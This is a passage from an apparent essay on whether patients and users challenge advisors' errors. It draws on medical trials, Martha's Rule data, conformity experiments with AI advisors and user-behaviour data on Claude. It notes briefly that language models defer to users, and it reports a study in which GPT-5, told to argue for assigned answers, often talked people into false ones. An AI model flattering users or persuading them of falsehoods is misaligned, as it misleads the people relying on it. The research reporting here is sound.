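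They were also about twice as likely to make a choice that matched their own values, though the reviewers rated this evidence low quality. Matching values is a sensible goal where medicine offers no single right answer, as with the two breast cancer operations that give equal survival. A surgeon who steers a woman towards the operation she would like less has advised her badly, and a decision aid may help her notice this. But a better match does not show that patients catch factual mistakes, such as a wrong dose or a missed infection, because their preferences have little bearing on whether the doctor is right about those.

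Courses that train patients to communicate have results closer to those of the prompt lists. Caminiti and colleagues summarise a review of 32 studies, in which training increased participation in eight of the ten trials that measured it, and the ability to express concerns in four out of five. Trained patients also received more information in seven of ten trials. But of the six trials that looked at health or the results of treatment, five found no significant effect or a mixed one.

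None of this shows that the training failed. When a doctor's advice is right, as it usually is, questioning it won't change the patient's treatment or health. Any improvement in health would have to come from the small share of consultations in which the advice was wrong, or from other effects, such as patients following a treatment more closely because they understand it. A trial with a few hundred patients could easily miss a benefit confined to a few of them.

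### Remembering advice and checking it

To find that benefit, researchers would have to record whether the advice was right. Han and colleagues found 29 scales and questionnaires in their 14 trials, which covered communication, decisions and patients' state of mind. The outcomes they list do not include errors that patients caught.

Recall doesn't show whether care improved, because it measures only how accurately patients remember advice. In the 2001 trial, researchers telephoned patients and compared what they remembered with what the oncologist had said on tape, so a patient who correctly remembered a mistaken dose would have scored a point. Remembering advice helps patients check it later, but it helps them just as much to follow advice that is wrong.

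Everyone in that trial received a copy of the tape within a week, which gave them a chance to check their doctor's advice. At home, away from the doctor, a patient can replay an explanation, compare it with a leaflet and play it to a relative. Patients who read their own medical notes can also check them without interrupting a consultation. They may know better than the clinic which tablets they take, which knee hurts or whether a relative had cancer, so they can spot mistakes in the record. Reading the notes spares patients the social cost of checking, but they still face that cost if they report a mistake.

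Counting the mistakes that patients report finding in their notes would come closer to measuring error detection than counting their questions. Someone would still have to verify the reports, since patients can misread an abbreviation or misremember a date, and follow up the real mistakes.

### Calling a second team

Martha's Rule, a scheme in English hospitals, lets worried patients and families take their concerns to someone other than the clinicians treating them. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Her family had raised concerns about her worsening condition, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. A sheet of questions would have done little to help her family, because they had already spoken up and needed someone to respond.

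Under the rule, staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, families and staff can also call for a rapid review by a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. This lowers the social cost of a challenge because the caller does not have to persuade the doctor in charge, but it may also raise that cost, since calling in outsiders implies more criticism than asking a question.

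NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports that hospitals recorded 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026.

| Who called | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carers | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Everyone | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer of care, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward. Another 1,930 led to some other change in treatment, such as a scan, antibiotics or oxygen. The other 1,832 led to no change. So 2,504 calls about deterioration changed the patient's care, which is nearly one in five of all calls. By April 2026, more than 600 calls had led to transfers and more than 2,100 to other changes, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

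Staff calls concerned acute deterioration twice as often as family calls did, as we would expect if knowledge makes a challenge more accurate. But a family that is wrong about an emergency may still be right that something has been missed. The 9,145 calls that did not concern acute deterioration included 494 about medication problems or delays, 392 about delayed investigations, and thousands about poor communication.

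Hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature to identify patients who are getting worse. From June 2025, they also recorded whether the score before each deterioration call would have triggered a review on its own. The score would not have done so in 1,816 of 2,255 cases (81%). Of those calls, 254 led to a transfer and 994 to another change in treatment. Families, patients and staff seem to notice problems that the measurements don't show. Patients can feel that something is wrong before their blood pressure changes, and a mother may see that her child is not behaving normally.

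The daily question provides rare evidence of what inviting patients to speak might add outside a consultation. Staff had asked it in 1,854 of the cases of acute deterioration, and the answer prompted the call in 448 of them. Care changed after 80% of those 448 calls, compared with 71% of the calls made for other reasons. Asking patients how they are may bring out worries they would not have volunteered. Nurses may equally be calling only about the most alarming answers, which would produce the same pattern.

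These figures all lack a control group. NHS England publishes them as management information and advises interpreting them with caution. A change in treatment after a call may be a warranted correction, but the ward team might have made the same change an hour later. It may also be a concession to a frightened family, as when a doctor gives in to a patient who presses for a particular drug. The figures also don't cover what happened to the patients afterwards, so we can't use them to work out how many lives the rule has saved.

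They also give little information about the people who never called. England has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, and in March 2026 there were 1,180 calls, or roughly one for every 1,300 admissions. Most patients have no reason to call, and some wards did not yet have the scheme, but some patients may not have known about it. In a survey of 115 people for Healthwatch Swindon's *Martha's Rule*, 43% had heard of the rule. After the rule was explained, 65% said they would feel comfortable using it. The share who would actually call may be lower, because people's predictions about speaking up can differ greatly from what they do.

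The government is expanding Martha's Rule before anyone has measured its effect against a comparison group. *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports that the scheme will reach maternity wards, and all accident and emergency departments by March 2028. *Martha's Rule in Action* (NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, 2026), an independent evaluation, studied three hospital trusts in depth but focused on how they introduced the rule and how people experienced it. Another national evaluation, described in *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* (NIHR), will examine the effects on workloads and resources and whether the scheme is good value for money.

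The prompt-list trials had control groups and found a small, uncertain rise in questions, but they did not record whether anyone caught an error. The hospital figures record thousands of changes in care, but not what would have happened without the calls. Comparing the hospitals that started in September 2024 with those that joined in August 2025 would help only partly, because the early ones had volunteered and may already have been better at listening. A simpler step would be to record the ward team's plan before the second team arrives. Reviewers could then see which calls changed the plan and judge whether the original plan was a mistake.

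## Do patients who press their doctors get what they ask for, even when it is wrong?

When doctors change a treatment after a Martha's Rule call, they may be correcting it or giving in to the caller. Researchers can tell which only if they know beforehand what the patient should receive. They can know this by choosing an illness and having an actor describe its symptoms to a doctor who doesn't know the patient is acting. The actor then asks for a treatment that may or may not suit the illness.

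A patient can press a doctor by requesting an outcome ("Could I have an antibiotic?") or by questioning the doctor's reasoning ("What makes you think it's a virus?"). The doctor can satisfy the request by writing a prescription, whether or not the drug will help. Answering the question requires a reason, and a doctor who looks for one may find that it is weak. We might therefore expect requests to change doctors' decisions whether or not the patient is right, and questions to change mainly the decisions that were wrong. Most of the evidence concerns requests, many of which patients make before the doctor has recommended anything. These early requests don't challenge advice, but they do test how readily an expert gives way.

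### Asking for an antidepressant

Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors on 298 visits to 152 primary care doctors in California and New York. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors, and they suspected an actor in only 13% of visits. Each actor portrayed either major depression or adjustment disorder, a milder condition in which someone reacts excessively to a stressful event such as a divorce.

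The researchers also varied what the actors asked for, according to NIH's *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* (2005). In about a third of the visits, the actor mentioned having seen a commercial for the antidepressant Paxil and asked for it. In another third, the actor mentioned a television programme about depression and asked for medication without naming a brand. In the remaining visits, the actor made no request.

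| Actor's request | Major depression: given an antidepressant | Adjustment disorder: given an antidepressant | Major depression: given acceptable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% | 56% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% | 98% |
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% | 90% |

Acceptable care meant an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist, or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Of the actors portraying major depression who requested nothing, 44% received none of these, compared with 10% of those who asked for Paxil and 2% of those who asked for medication in general. In these visits, pressing the doctor made a serious omission less likely.

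The same request had a worse effect in adjustment disorder. Asking for Paxil raised the share of patients prescribed an antidepressant from 10% to 55%. Richard Kravitz, who led the trial, told NIH that no evidence supported antidepressants for this condition and called prescribing them in such cases "at the margin of clinical appropriateness".

A general request led to more acceptable care and fewer doubtful prescriptions than a request for Paxil. For every hundred patients with major depression, 42 more received acceptable care with a general request than with no request, compared with 34 more with a Paxil request. For every hundred with adjustment disorder, a general request added 29 doubtful prescriptions, compared with 45 for a Paxil request. Whether encouraging patients to ask would improve care overall depends on which patients then ask and on how one weighs untreated depression against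 an unneeded drug.

The table also shows how well doctors told the two conditions apart. When actors requested nothing, doctors prescribed an antidepressant 21 percentage points more often for major depression than for adjustment disorder, the milder condition. The gap was 37 points after a general request, but it disappeared after a request for Paxil. Each prescribing rate is based on only about 50 visits, so the increase from 21 to 37 points may be due to chance. The drop from 37 points to no gap is probably too large to be.

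Doctors often prescribed a different drug from the one the actors requested, or no antidepressant at all. When actors portraying major depression asked for Paxil and received a prescription, it was for Paxil or its generic equivalent only about 25% of the time, compared with 60% for adjustment disorder. This means about 13% of all actors who asked for Paxil while portraying depression were prescribed it or its generic, as were 33% of those portraying adjustment disorder. NEJM Clinician reports that, across both kinds of request, doctors denied an antidepressant in 36% of the visits for depression and 53% of those for adjustment disorder.

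Requests may have affected doctors partly by giving them information, not just by putting pressure on them. The actors also complained of wrist or back pain, which could easily have taken up the visit, and doctors learned from a request that the patient was worried about their mood. Doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis in 88% of the depression visits with a request and 65% of those without. For adjustment disorder, the figures were 50% and 18%. A doctor who overlooked depression and reconsiders after a request is not giving in. But a general request revealed the same worry as a request for Paxil, so this information cannot easily explain why doctors were so much worse at distinguishing the two conditions when the actor named a drug.

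Kravitz told HealthDay (2005) that requests had a powerful influence however patients phrased them. According to California Healthline's *Prescriptions More Likely When Patients Mention Specific Drugs From Advertisements, Study Finds*, he also said that patients with major depression or adjustment disorder got the best care when they mentioned antidepressants without naming one. The prescribing rates support this for major depression, but patients with adjustment disorder received the fewest doubtful prescriptions when they didn't ask for medication.

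The actors were all insured, middle-aged white women, and doctors may respond differently to other patients.

### An invitation or a demand

A vaguer request might lead to better decisions because it prompts doctors to assess the patient more thoroughly. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression*, by deGier, describes a follow-up in which Mitchell Feldman and other members of the team analysed how thoroughly doctors had assessed the actors in the same visits. Doctors asked an average of 0.80 more questions about the patient's history of depression after a general request than after no request. They asked 0.45 more after a request for Paxil, but this result was only marginally significant. General requests also made doctors more likely to ask about suicide. Neither kind of request seemed to distract them from the wrist or back pain.

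Feldman suggested that doctors may take a general request as an invitation to discuss the diagnosis and the options, and a request for a brand as "a consumer demand for medical services". This would explain the prescribing rates, but the evidence for it is weak. Doctors asked five to seven questions about depression per visit, and the average differed by only about a third of a question between the two kinds of request. The reported results compare each kind of request with no request, not with the other kind. Doctors who asked more questions also diagnosed depression and gave acceptable care more often, but that may be because a doctor who already suspects depression has more reason to ask about it.

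The comparison also complicates the idea that specific challenges are better than vague ones. Being specific should help when it concerns the error, but the actors who asked for Paxil were specific only about what they wanted, which gave the doctor no reason to think that any judgement was mistaken. A patient who says "I haven't enjoyed anything for two months" gives the doctor useful evidence without naming a treatment.

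The trial shows that requests for an outcome can change both good and bad decisions, and that their wording matters. None of the actors asked the doctor to justify anything, so the trial supports asking for justification only indirectly, through the finding that the request that left more for the doctor to decide led to better decisions.

### Naming a painkiller

Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues (2017), in *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, ran a similar comparison with a riskier drug. They showed 192 primary care doctors a roughly five-minute film of an actor playing a patient with back pain and symptoms that strongly suggested sciatica. Half the doctors saw a patient who wanted help with the pain. The other half saw one who had taken a spouse's leftover oxycodone, a strong opioid, and said, "it really worked. I was amazed". The doctors then explained how they would treat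 the patient.

Of the doctors who heard a patient ask for oxycodone, 20% said they would prescribe it, compared with 1% of the others. They were also more likely to say they would prescribe any narcotic (66% versus 55%), but this difference was not statistically significant. U.S. Pharmacist reports that patients who asked for oxycodone were more likely to get a strong narcotic and less likely to get a weak one. The request more clearly affected which narcotic doctors chose than whether they prescribed one, and most doctors who heard it still would not prescribe oxycodone.

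Asking also made some doctors suspicious of the patient. Among doctors who heard the patient mention oxycodone, 21% listed drug-seeking (trying to get drugs without a medical need) as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of the others. This suspicion was usually tentative. In interviews with 95 of the doctors who had seen the oxycodone film, 52 brought up drug-seeking, but only two decided it was the most likely explanation. Doctors who listed it were also about as likely as the rest to prescribe oxycodone. Even so, patients in real pain have some reason to worry about how such a request will sound.

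The two films differed in more than the form of the request. The patient who mentioned oxycodone also offered evidence that it worked and admitted to taking someone else's medicine. Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review based on recordings of consultations, observe that such admissions put pressure on doctors because they imply that the patient will get the treatment anyway. Doctors may also find it easier to refuse a patient on a screen than one sitting in front of them. Fischer and colleagues did not classify oxycodone as right or wrong for this patient, so their results can't be divided into warranted and unwarranted changes. The results support the claim that naming a product makes doctors more likely to prescribe it, but they offer no evidence about questions, since neither patient asked one.

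### Antibiotics, wanted and unwanted

Antibiotics do little for most coughs and sore throats, which are usually viral or clear up by themselves, so patients who ask for them are often asking for the wrong treatment. In *Combined assessment of clinical and patient factors on doctors' decisions to prescribe* (Strumiło, Chlabicz and colleagues, 2016), trainee doctors sat in on 1,456 consultations for respiratory infections in Białystok, Poland, and noted the patient's symptoms, what the patient said and what the doctor prescribed. Just over half of the patients received an antibiotic.

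Patients asked directly for an antibiotic in 17% of the consultations and asked not to have one in 5%. After adjusting for symptoms, asking for an antibiotic multiplied the odds of a prescription by 1.87, and asking not to have one multiplied them by 0.34. For a patient who otherwise had a 50% chance of a prescription, asking for one would raise that chance to about 65%, and asking not to have one would lower it to about 25%.

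A patient who asks not to have an antibiotic is also requesting an outcome. This request often improves care in these illnesses, but only because the patient happens to want what the evidence favours. If a doctor gives in to requests both for and against antibiotics, the quality of care will depend on how well informed the patient is, and a patient with a bacterial infection who refuses antibiotics may come to harm.

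The doctors' own reading of the symptoms apparently led to far more doubtful prescriptions than anything patients said. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were 13 times higher when the patient was wheezing, although wheezing often accompanies bronchitis, which is nearly always viral. The trainees only observed the consultations, so some of the patients who asked for antibiotics may have been sicker in ways that nobody recorded.

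In a larger and more recent audit, doctors seemed to respond even more strongly to what they thought patients wanted. *The effect of a GP's perception of a patient request for antibiotics* (Domen, Aabenhus and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,982 consultations for coughs and sore throats in 18 European countries. Doctors recorded a request for antibiotics in 12% of them. After adjustment for severity, fever, age and other factors, a perceived request multiplied the odds of a prescription by 4.35, which would raise a 50% chance to 81%.

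The odds ratio was 2.87 for infections of the lower airways, 5.05 for throat infections and 13.86 for flu-like illness. In relative terms, the effect was largest where antibiotics are least likely to help. The estimate for flu-like illness is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 35, and a large odds ratio can reflect a modest number of prescriptions if few patients would otherwise have received one. Still, if doctors gave in only when the right treatment was uncertain, we would expect the opposite pattern.

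The doctors who wrote the prescriptions also recorded whether they thought the patient had asked for antibiotics. A doctor who had prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic may have been more likely to record that the patient wanted it. Doctors also misjudge what patients want, so some may have prescribed antibiotics because they wrongly thought the patient had asked for them.

### The doctor's side of the social cost

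All the doctors interviewed for *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs* had at some point prescribed an unnecessary drug because an older patient asked for it. Most said they did so mainly because they feared damaging their relationship with the patient. They worried that a patient they refused would stop following treatment for a chronic illness, or that their own reputation would suffer. They usually refused unnecessary antibiotics and opioids but granted requests for drugs they thought would do little harm.

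Disagreeing can therefore be socially difficult for the advisor too. If asking becomes easier for patients but refusing becomes no easier for doctors, decisions will move towards what patients want, and whether that improves the decisions depends on how well patients judge. Doctors can learn to refuse without giving offence. I.M. Matters' *Successful strategies found for refusing antidepressant requests* (2010) describes a study of the refusals in the antidepressant trial, which found that a patient-based approach worked best for keeping patients satisfied. A language model has no such relationship to protect, though models also defer to users.

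### Questions that show knowledge

The closest test of asking a question, rather than making a request, is a 2011 audit study in China. Currie, Lin and Zhang sent pairs of actors with the same flu-like complaints to the same doctors. Both actors described their symptoms, but one also asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to the actors who asked, and told them more about side effects. But those conversations went less well, so asking appears to have had a social cost.

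The question may have made the doctors reconsider. Or they may have concluded that this patient did not want antibiotics, and granted an unspoken request. They may also have already known the drug was unnecessary and hesitated to prescribe it to someone who might notice. Chinese doctors had strong financial incentives to prescribe. In *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, Currie, Lin and Meng used actors again to separate the effect of those incentives from that of patient demand, and concluded that the overuse came mainly from the doctors' side. If so, a knowledgeable question may have worked by making the doctor feel watched, and might do much less to correct a doctor who was honestly mistaken.

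All the actors in the 2011 study reported symptoms that did not call for antibiotics, so every prescription that the question prevented counted as an improvement. The study therefore can't show whether the same question would also lead doctors to withhold antibiotics from patients who need them. The antidepressant trial avoided this problem by including one condition that called for treatment and one that did not. An equally demanding test of questions would have some patients with bacterial infections and others with viral infections ask the doctor to explain the diagnosis, then compare how often each group received the right treatment.

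The distinction is even less clear in real conversations. Stivers and Tate describe a set of 68 recorded visits by adults with respiratory infections, in which only one patient asked outright for antibiotics. In another nine visits, patients lobbied openly in other ways, such as by saying that the drug had worked before. Much of the pressure is less obvious. A parent who has just heard that a child has a virus may ask "Did you check her throat?", which on its face is a question about the doctor's reasoning. Yet doctors are more likely to believe that a parent expects antibiotics when the parent resists a viral diagnosis in this way. Patients are also more likely to resist a recommendation with a question such as "So there's no medicine?" than with a refusal. Doctors in both the United States and China are more likely to prescribe antibiotics inappropriately when parents resist treatment without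 them.

A question about a doctor's reasoning can therefore work as a request if the doctor takes it as one. Doctors can make this less likely by explaining their reasoning before anyone asks. Some describe their findings as they examine a child, saying, for instance, that the ears look normal and the chest sounds clear. Parents who hear this are less likely to resist when the doctor recommends a treatment other than antibiotics.

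## Do people object to an AI more readily than to a person?

A patient who hesitates to ask a doctor "Are you sure it's a virus?" may ask a chatbot the same question freely. There is fairly good evidence that people worry less about being judged by a machine than by a person, but little evidence that they object more readily to what a machine tells them.

### Less fear of judgement

Vereckey, in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In the first, 965 people imagined a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that the cause was beyond their control, such as medical bills, and others that it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most wanted to explain the problem to a human advisor unless the cause was embarrassing. People consistently rated human advisors as more competent,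 so many of those who chose the AI apparently gave up some expertise to avoid judgement.

The second experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisors seemed. More people chose the AI when the problem was more embarrassing and when the researchers described the AI as highly skilled. The researchers concluded that people weigh an advisor's competence against the risk of being judged. In the third experiment, people wrote to a human or AI advisor about an embarrassing problem of their own, and the researchers paid them more for revealing more. Participants tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% of the time when writing to an AI.

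These experiments measured disclosure, which differs from objection. *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* quotes the paper's explanation that confessing a mistake to an expert risks "their judgment of your character". The risk in objecting is instead that it implies a poor opinion of the advisor, which is the source of insinuation anxiety. Someone might readily tell a chatbot about a shopping habit but see no reason to contradict its advice on the resulting debt. But patients also hold back questions for fear of looking ignorant, and an AI should make those questions easier to ask.

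Not everyone expects a person to be judgemental. In the 2026 paper *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human. The 1,279 who chose the AI thought it much less judgemental than a person, by 1.17 standard deviations. Those who chose a human thought the two equally non-judgemental. An AI can remove little social cost for people who did not expect any. The people who say chatbots feel safer may be mostly those who already preferred them.

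### Following a machine without fearing it

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with others. In normative conformity, people want acceptance or fear disapproval. In informational conformity, they think the others are more likely to be right. Lowering the social cost of disagreement should weaken normative conformity but not informational conformity.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. Participants in Russia judged moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several, after hearing answers that contradicted the usual view. Some heard these answers from six people on a video call who were secretly working for the researchers. Others heard them from what they believed was an AI, which gave its answer either alone or with a sentence or two of reasoning. Participants then gave their own answers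 aloud and on a private form.

With the six people, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones. With the AI, the figure was 2.6% when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it did not. One participant whose AI gave no reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." People clearly felt little need to pretend to agree with the machine. Yet the AI that gave reasons influenced answers about as much as the six people did, and significantly more than the AI that gave none. Participants apparently believed the answers it led them to, since they almost always wrote the same ones in private.

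The comparison sets six people beside one AI, so part of the gap may be due to the difference in number rather than the difference between people and machines. Participants might have given few insincere answers with a single human stranger too.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) summarises an older research tradition called Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people unthinkingly apply social rules to computers. According to the paper, normative conformity to robots and other artificial agents is generally weaker than to humans, but it can grow when a robot looks or behaves more like a person. Informational conformity to robots is stronger when the task is uncertain.

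Tsuchiya and Baba's own experiment tested whether several AIs create the same kind of pressure as a group of people. They asked 348 people to make 50 predictions each, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and answered again. The advice came with written explanations, but participants could not question it.

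When three AIs agreed on a wrong answer, people who had first given the right one kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the type of prediction. When one of the three AIs dissented from the wrong majority, this over-reliance fell, and people kept their right answer 60% to 75% of the time.

This resembles the effect of a human majority, but participants reported little social pressure. On average, they rated the AIs' pushiness between about 1.0 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change how often people followed them, although one participant complained that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy". Participants who felt more pressure switched to the AIs' answer significantly more often in only two of the twelve groups. Agreement among the AIs was a reasonable sign of accuracy, so following it was often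 sensible. Most participants probably cared more about being right than about being polite.

### Standing up to a chatbot

Someone whose advisor contradicts them has a good opportunity to object. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, gave 48 people in France 20 questions about surviving in the wilderness, each with three possible answers. An experimenter following a single script chatted with half of the participants as "Hugo", a human researcher, and with the other half as "COCCO", a chatbot. In both roles, the experimenter contradicted whatever answer the participant gave on up to ten of the questions, sometimes adding a hint.

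| | Chatbot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer when contradicted | 64% | 31% |
| Changed answer when contradicted without a hint | 50% | 13% |
| Messages asking for a hint | 56 | 18 |
| Messages asking for clarification of a question | 8 | 23 |
| Messages justifying an answer | 4 | 75 |
| Messages expressing doubt about one's own answer | 15 | 61 |
| Messages saying goodbye | 4 | 39 |

People were less polite to the chatbot and asked it for help more freely, as we would expect if the social cost were lower. But they gave in to it twice as often. The difference was largest when the assistant contradicted them without offering any information. Those who changed their answers most often for the chatbot also tended to think they had done worse on the questions, so they may have given in without being convinced.

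People may be more willing to stand by an answer in front of a human audience. In the experiments by So and colleagues, too, people justified themselves more often to humans. Someone who feels obliged to give a reason has to look for one, and may find a good one. If so, removing the audience removes a motive to argue as well as a motive to stay silent. This is only one reading of the results, and a few talkative participants could account for many of the 75 justifications.

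The two conditions also differed in more than the label. COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about twelve, and Hugo's wording varied more. Participants may have assumed the researchers were testing the chatbot and wanted them to follow it. The assistants contradicted right and wrong answers alike, so the rate of changed answers does not show which group made better decisions.

In the fourth experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them by text, for up to five minutes each, with either another participant or GPT-5. The advisor had instructions to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. In the last conversation,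 the advisor always opposed the participant's answer. When the advisor's answer was false, participants held out 67% of the time against a human but only 37% of the time against the AI.

The AI may simply have argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Believing that the advisor was a machine apparently made little difference by itself. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of advisor they had, and 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. About half of those with a human also thought they were talking to an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as the other participants with a human advisor.

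Across all four experiments, participants asked probing questions in 50% of conversations and openly disagreed in 31%. By design, the advisor opposed the participant's initial answer in about 60% of conversations, so people voiced at most about half of their disagreements. These figures pool human and AI advisors, but most advisors were AIs, so people often left disagreements unspoken even with an AI.

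Expectations about competence also affect whether people take advice. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, recruited more than 1,100 people and gave them identical advice, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People changed their answers more often in response to the AI when dating paintings, recognising cities and guessing incomes. Most expected an AI to do better than the average person at these tasks. For detecting sarcasm, which 80% expected people to do better, they changed their answers more often in response to the human. Participants had no conversation with the advisor, so worry about offending it is unlikely to explain the difference.

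The lower social cost of objecting to an AI can therefore make people more likely to object, while the AI's perceived competence makes them less likely to. Suppose a person objects whenever the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the benefit of catching an error, exceeds the social cost plus the effort. Let the benefit be 100, the effort 5, and the social cost 10 with a human and zero with an AI. If the person thinks the human has a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected benefit of objecting is 20 and the social cost plus effort is 15, so they object. If they think the AI has a 4% chance of being wrong, the expected benefit is 4 and the effort is 5, so they stay silent even with no social cost.

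### How often users question Claude

Outside experiments, users choose when to object. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. A Claude model labelled each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use, such as giving examples or checking facts.

Users built on earlier replies to refine their work in 85.7% of the conversations, but they scrutinized Claude's replies much less often. According to Anthropic, they questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations, checked facts in 8.7% and pointed out missing context in 20.3%. Anthropic had excluded greetings, test messages and idle chat, so the rates across all conversations would be lower.

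Users were 5.6 times as likely to question the AI's reasoning in conversations where they iterated. Given the overall rate, this implies that they questioned it in about 18% of conversations with iteration and 3% of those without. Part of the gap may come from the definitions, because a user who questions an answer and gets a better one has also iterated. Longer conversations also contain more answers to question. The comparison therefore cannot show that persuading people to continue a conversation would make them more critical.

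Users scrutinised Claude's work less when Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for an output such as a document, program or interactive tool. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the overall rates and the gaps that Anthropic reports.

| What users did | All conversations | Without an artifact | With an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8% | 16.2% | 13.1% |
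| Checked facts | 8.7% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Pointed out missing context | 20.3% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

The drops are 3.1, 3.7 and 5.2 percentage points. Fact-checking is rare, so its drop is large in relative terms, about two-fifths of the rate without an artifact. Users in conversations with an artifact were also 9.7 points more likely to iterate and 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal. They gave Claude more instructions but questioned it less, so a long exchange does not necessarily involve much scrutiny.

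Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking. But the data are correlational, and the tasks differ. Someone designing a web page may care less about facts than someone asking about a law. Users can also check the work where Anthropic cannot see it, by running a program, opening a source or showing a draft to a colleague.

These rates cannot show whether people challenge AI more than they challenge humans, because Anthropic has no matching sample of conversations with human advisors. The cancer patients' roughly eleven questions per consultation are not a fair comparison, because they include simple requests for information. The rates do show that most users don't question a chatbot's reasoning, even though it can't take offence.

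### Other people still take offence

People can also use an AI to check a human's advice. A patient whose medicine causes a tremor could ask a chatbot about it without upsetting the doctor. But to change the prescription, the patient would still have to go back to the doctor, who may not like that the doubt came from a chatbot.

*Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) reports four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with roughly 180 to 300 participants. Participants imagined advising a client, for example on investments or travel, who then consulted either another human or an AI. They felt less motivated to keep working with clients who had consulted an AI, and thought them less competent and less warm. They reacted this way even when the client had used the AI only for background information. The researchers suggest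 that human advisors feel insulted by being compared with something they consider much less capable.

Only participants in the first experiment had real experience as advisors, and all of them were reacting to imagined clients. An advisor who has known a client for years may react differently. Clients can also avoid a bad reaction to the AI by asking the question it suggested as if it were their own, but they still face the usual awkwardness of challenging an advisor.

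Other people's opinions can also influence whether users follow an AI's advice. In an online experiment, Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found that people concerned about how others saw them disregarded AI advice and did worse at the task, even though those opinions didn't affect their pay. Following the AI carried the social cost here, which led people to rely on it too little. An employee whose manager can see every accepted suggestion might reject good ones to avoid looking dependent on the AI.

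### Varying only the social cost

People do not reliably challenge an advisor more often when objecting is socially easier. They confide more readily in an AI than in a person when they are embarrassed, and participants in the French experiment asked a chatbot for more help than they asked a human, but they also gave in to the chatbot more often. None of these experiments varied only the social cost of objecting. Replacing a person with an AI also changes how competent the advisor seems, and often how quickly and how well it argues.

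A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same chatbot, with the same stated accuracy and the same mix of right and wrong answers. Researchers would tell half the participants that the person who wrote the answers will read their replies, and tell the other half that nobody will. The only intended difference would be whether an objection could offend someone. The researchers would then count objections to right and wrong answers separately and record each participant's final decision. Sah and colleagues used a similar design in their lottery experiments, but they recorded choices rather than objections.

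## Why do users who are free to object still miss the AI's errors?

Users who are free to object still have to doubt the AI's answer before they can challenge it. Automation bias is one of the main reasons they don't notice its errors.

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction despite having better evidence available. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to apply to a government agency. If the chatbot leaves out a required form and the user never looks for one, the user makes an error of omission. If the chatbot wrongly gives Friday as the deadline and the user plans around it, even though the agency's notice is open in another window and gives Monday, the user makes an error of commission. The missing form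 is harder to challenge because the answer contains no false statement to point to.

### Watching the gauges

*Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA in the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew computer-simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had a monitoring aid that told them when to respond and which button to press. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

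The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They could have ignored the aid without embarrassing anyone, so fear of giving offence can't explain these errors.

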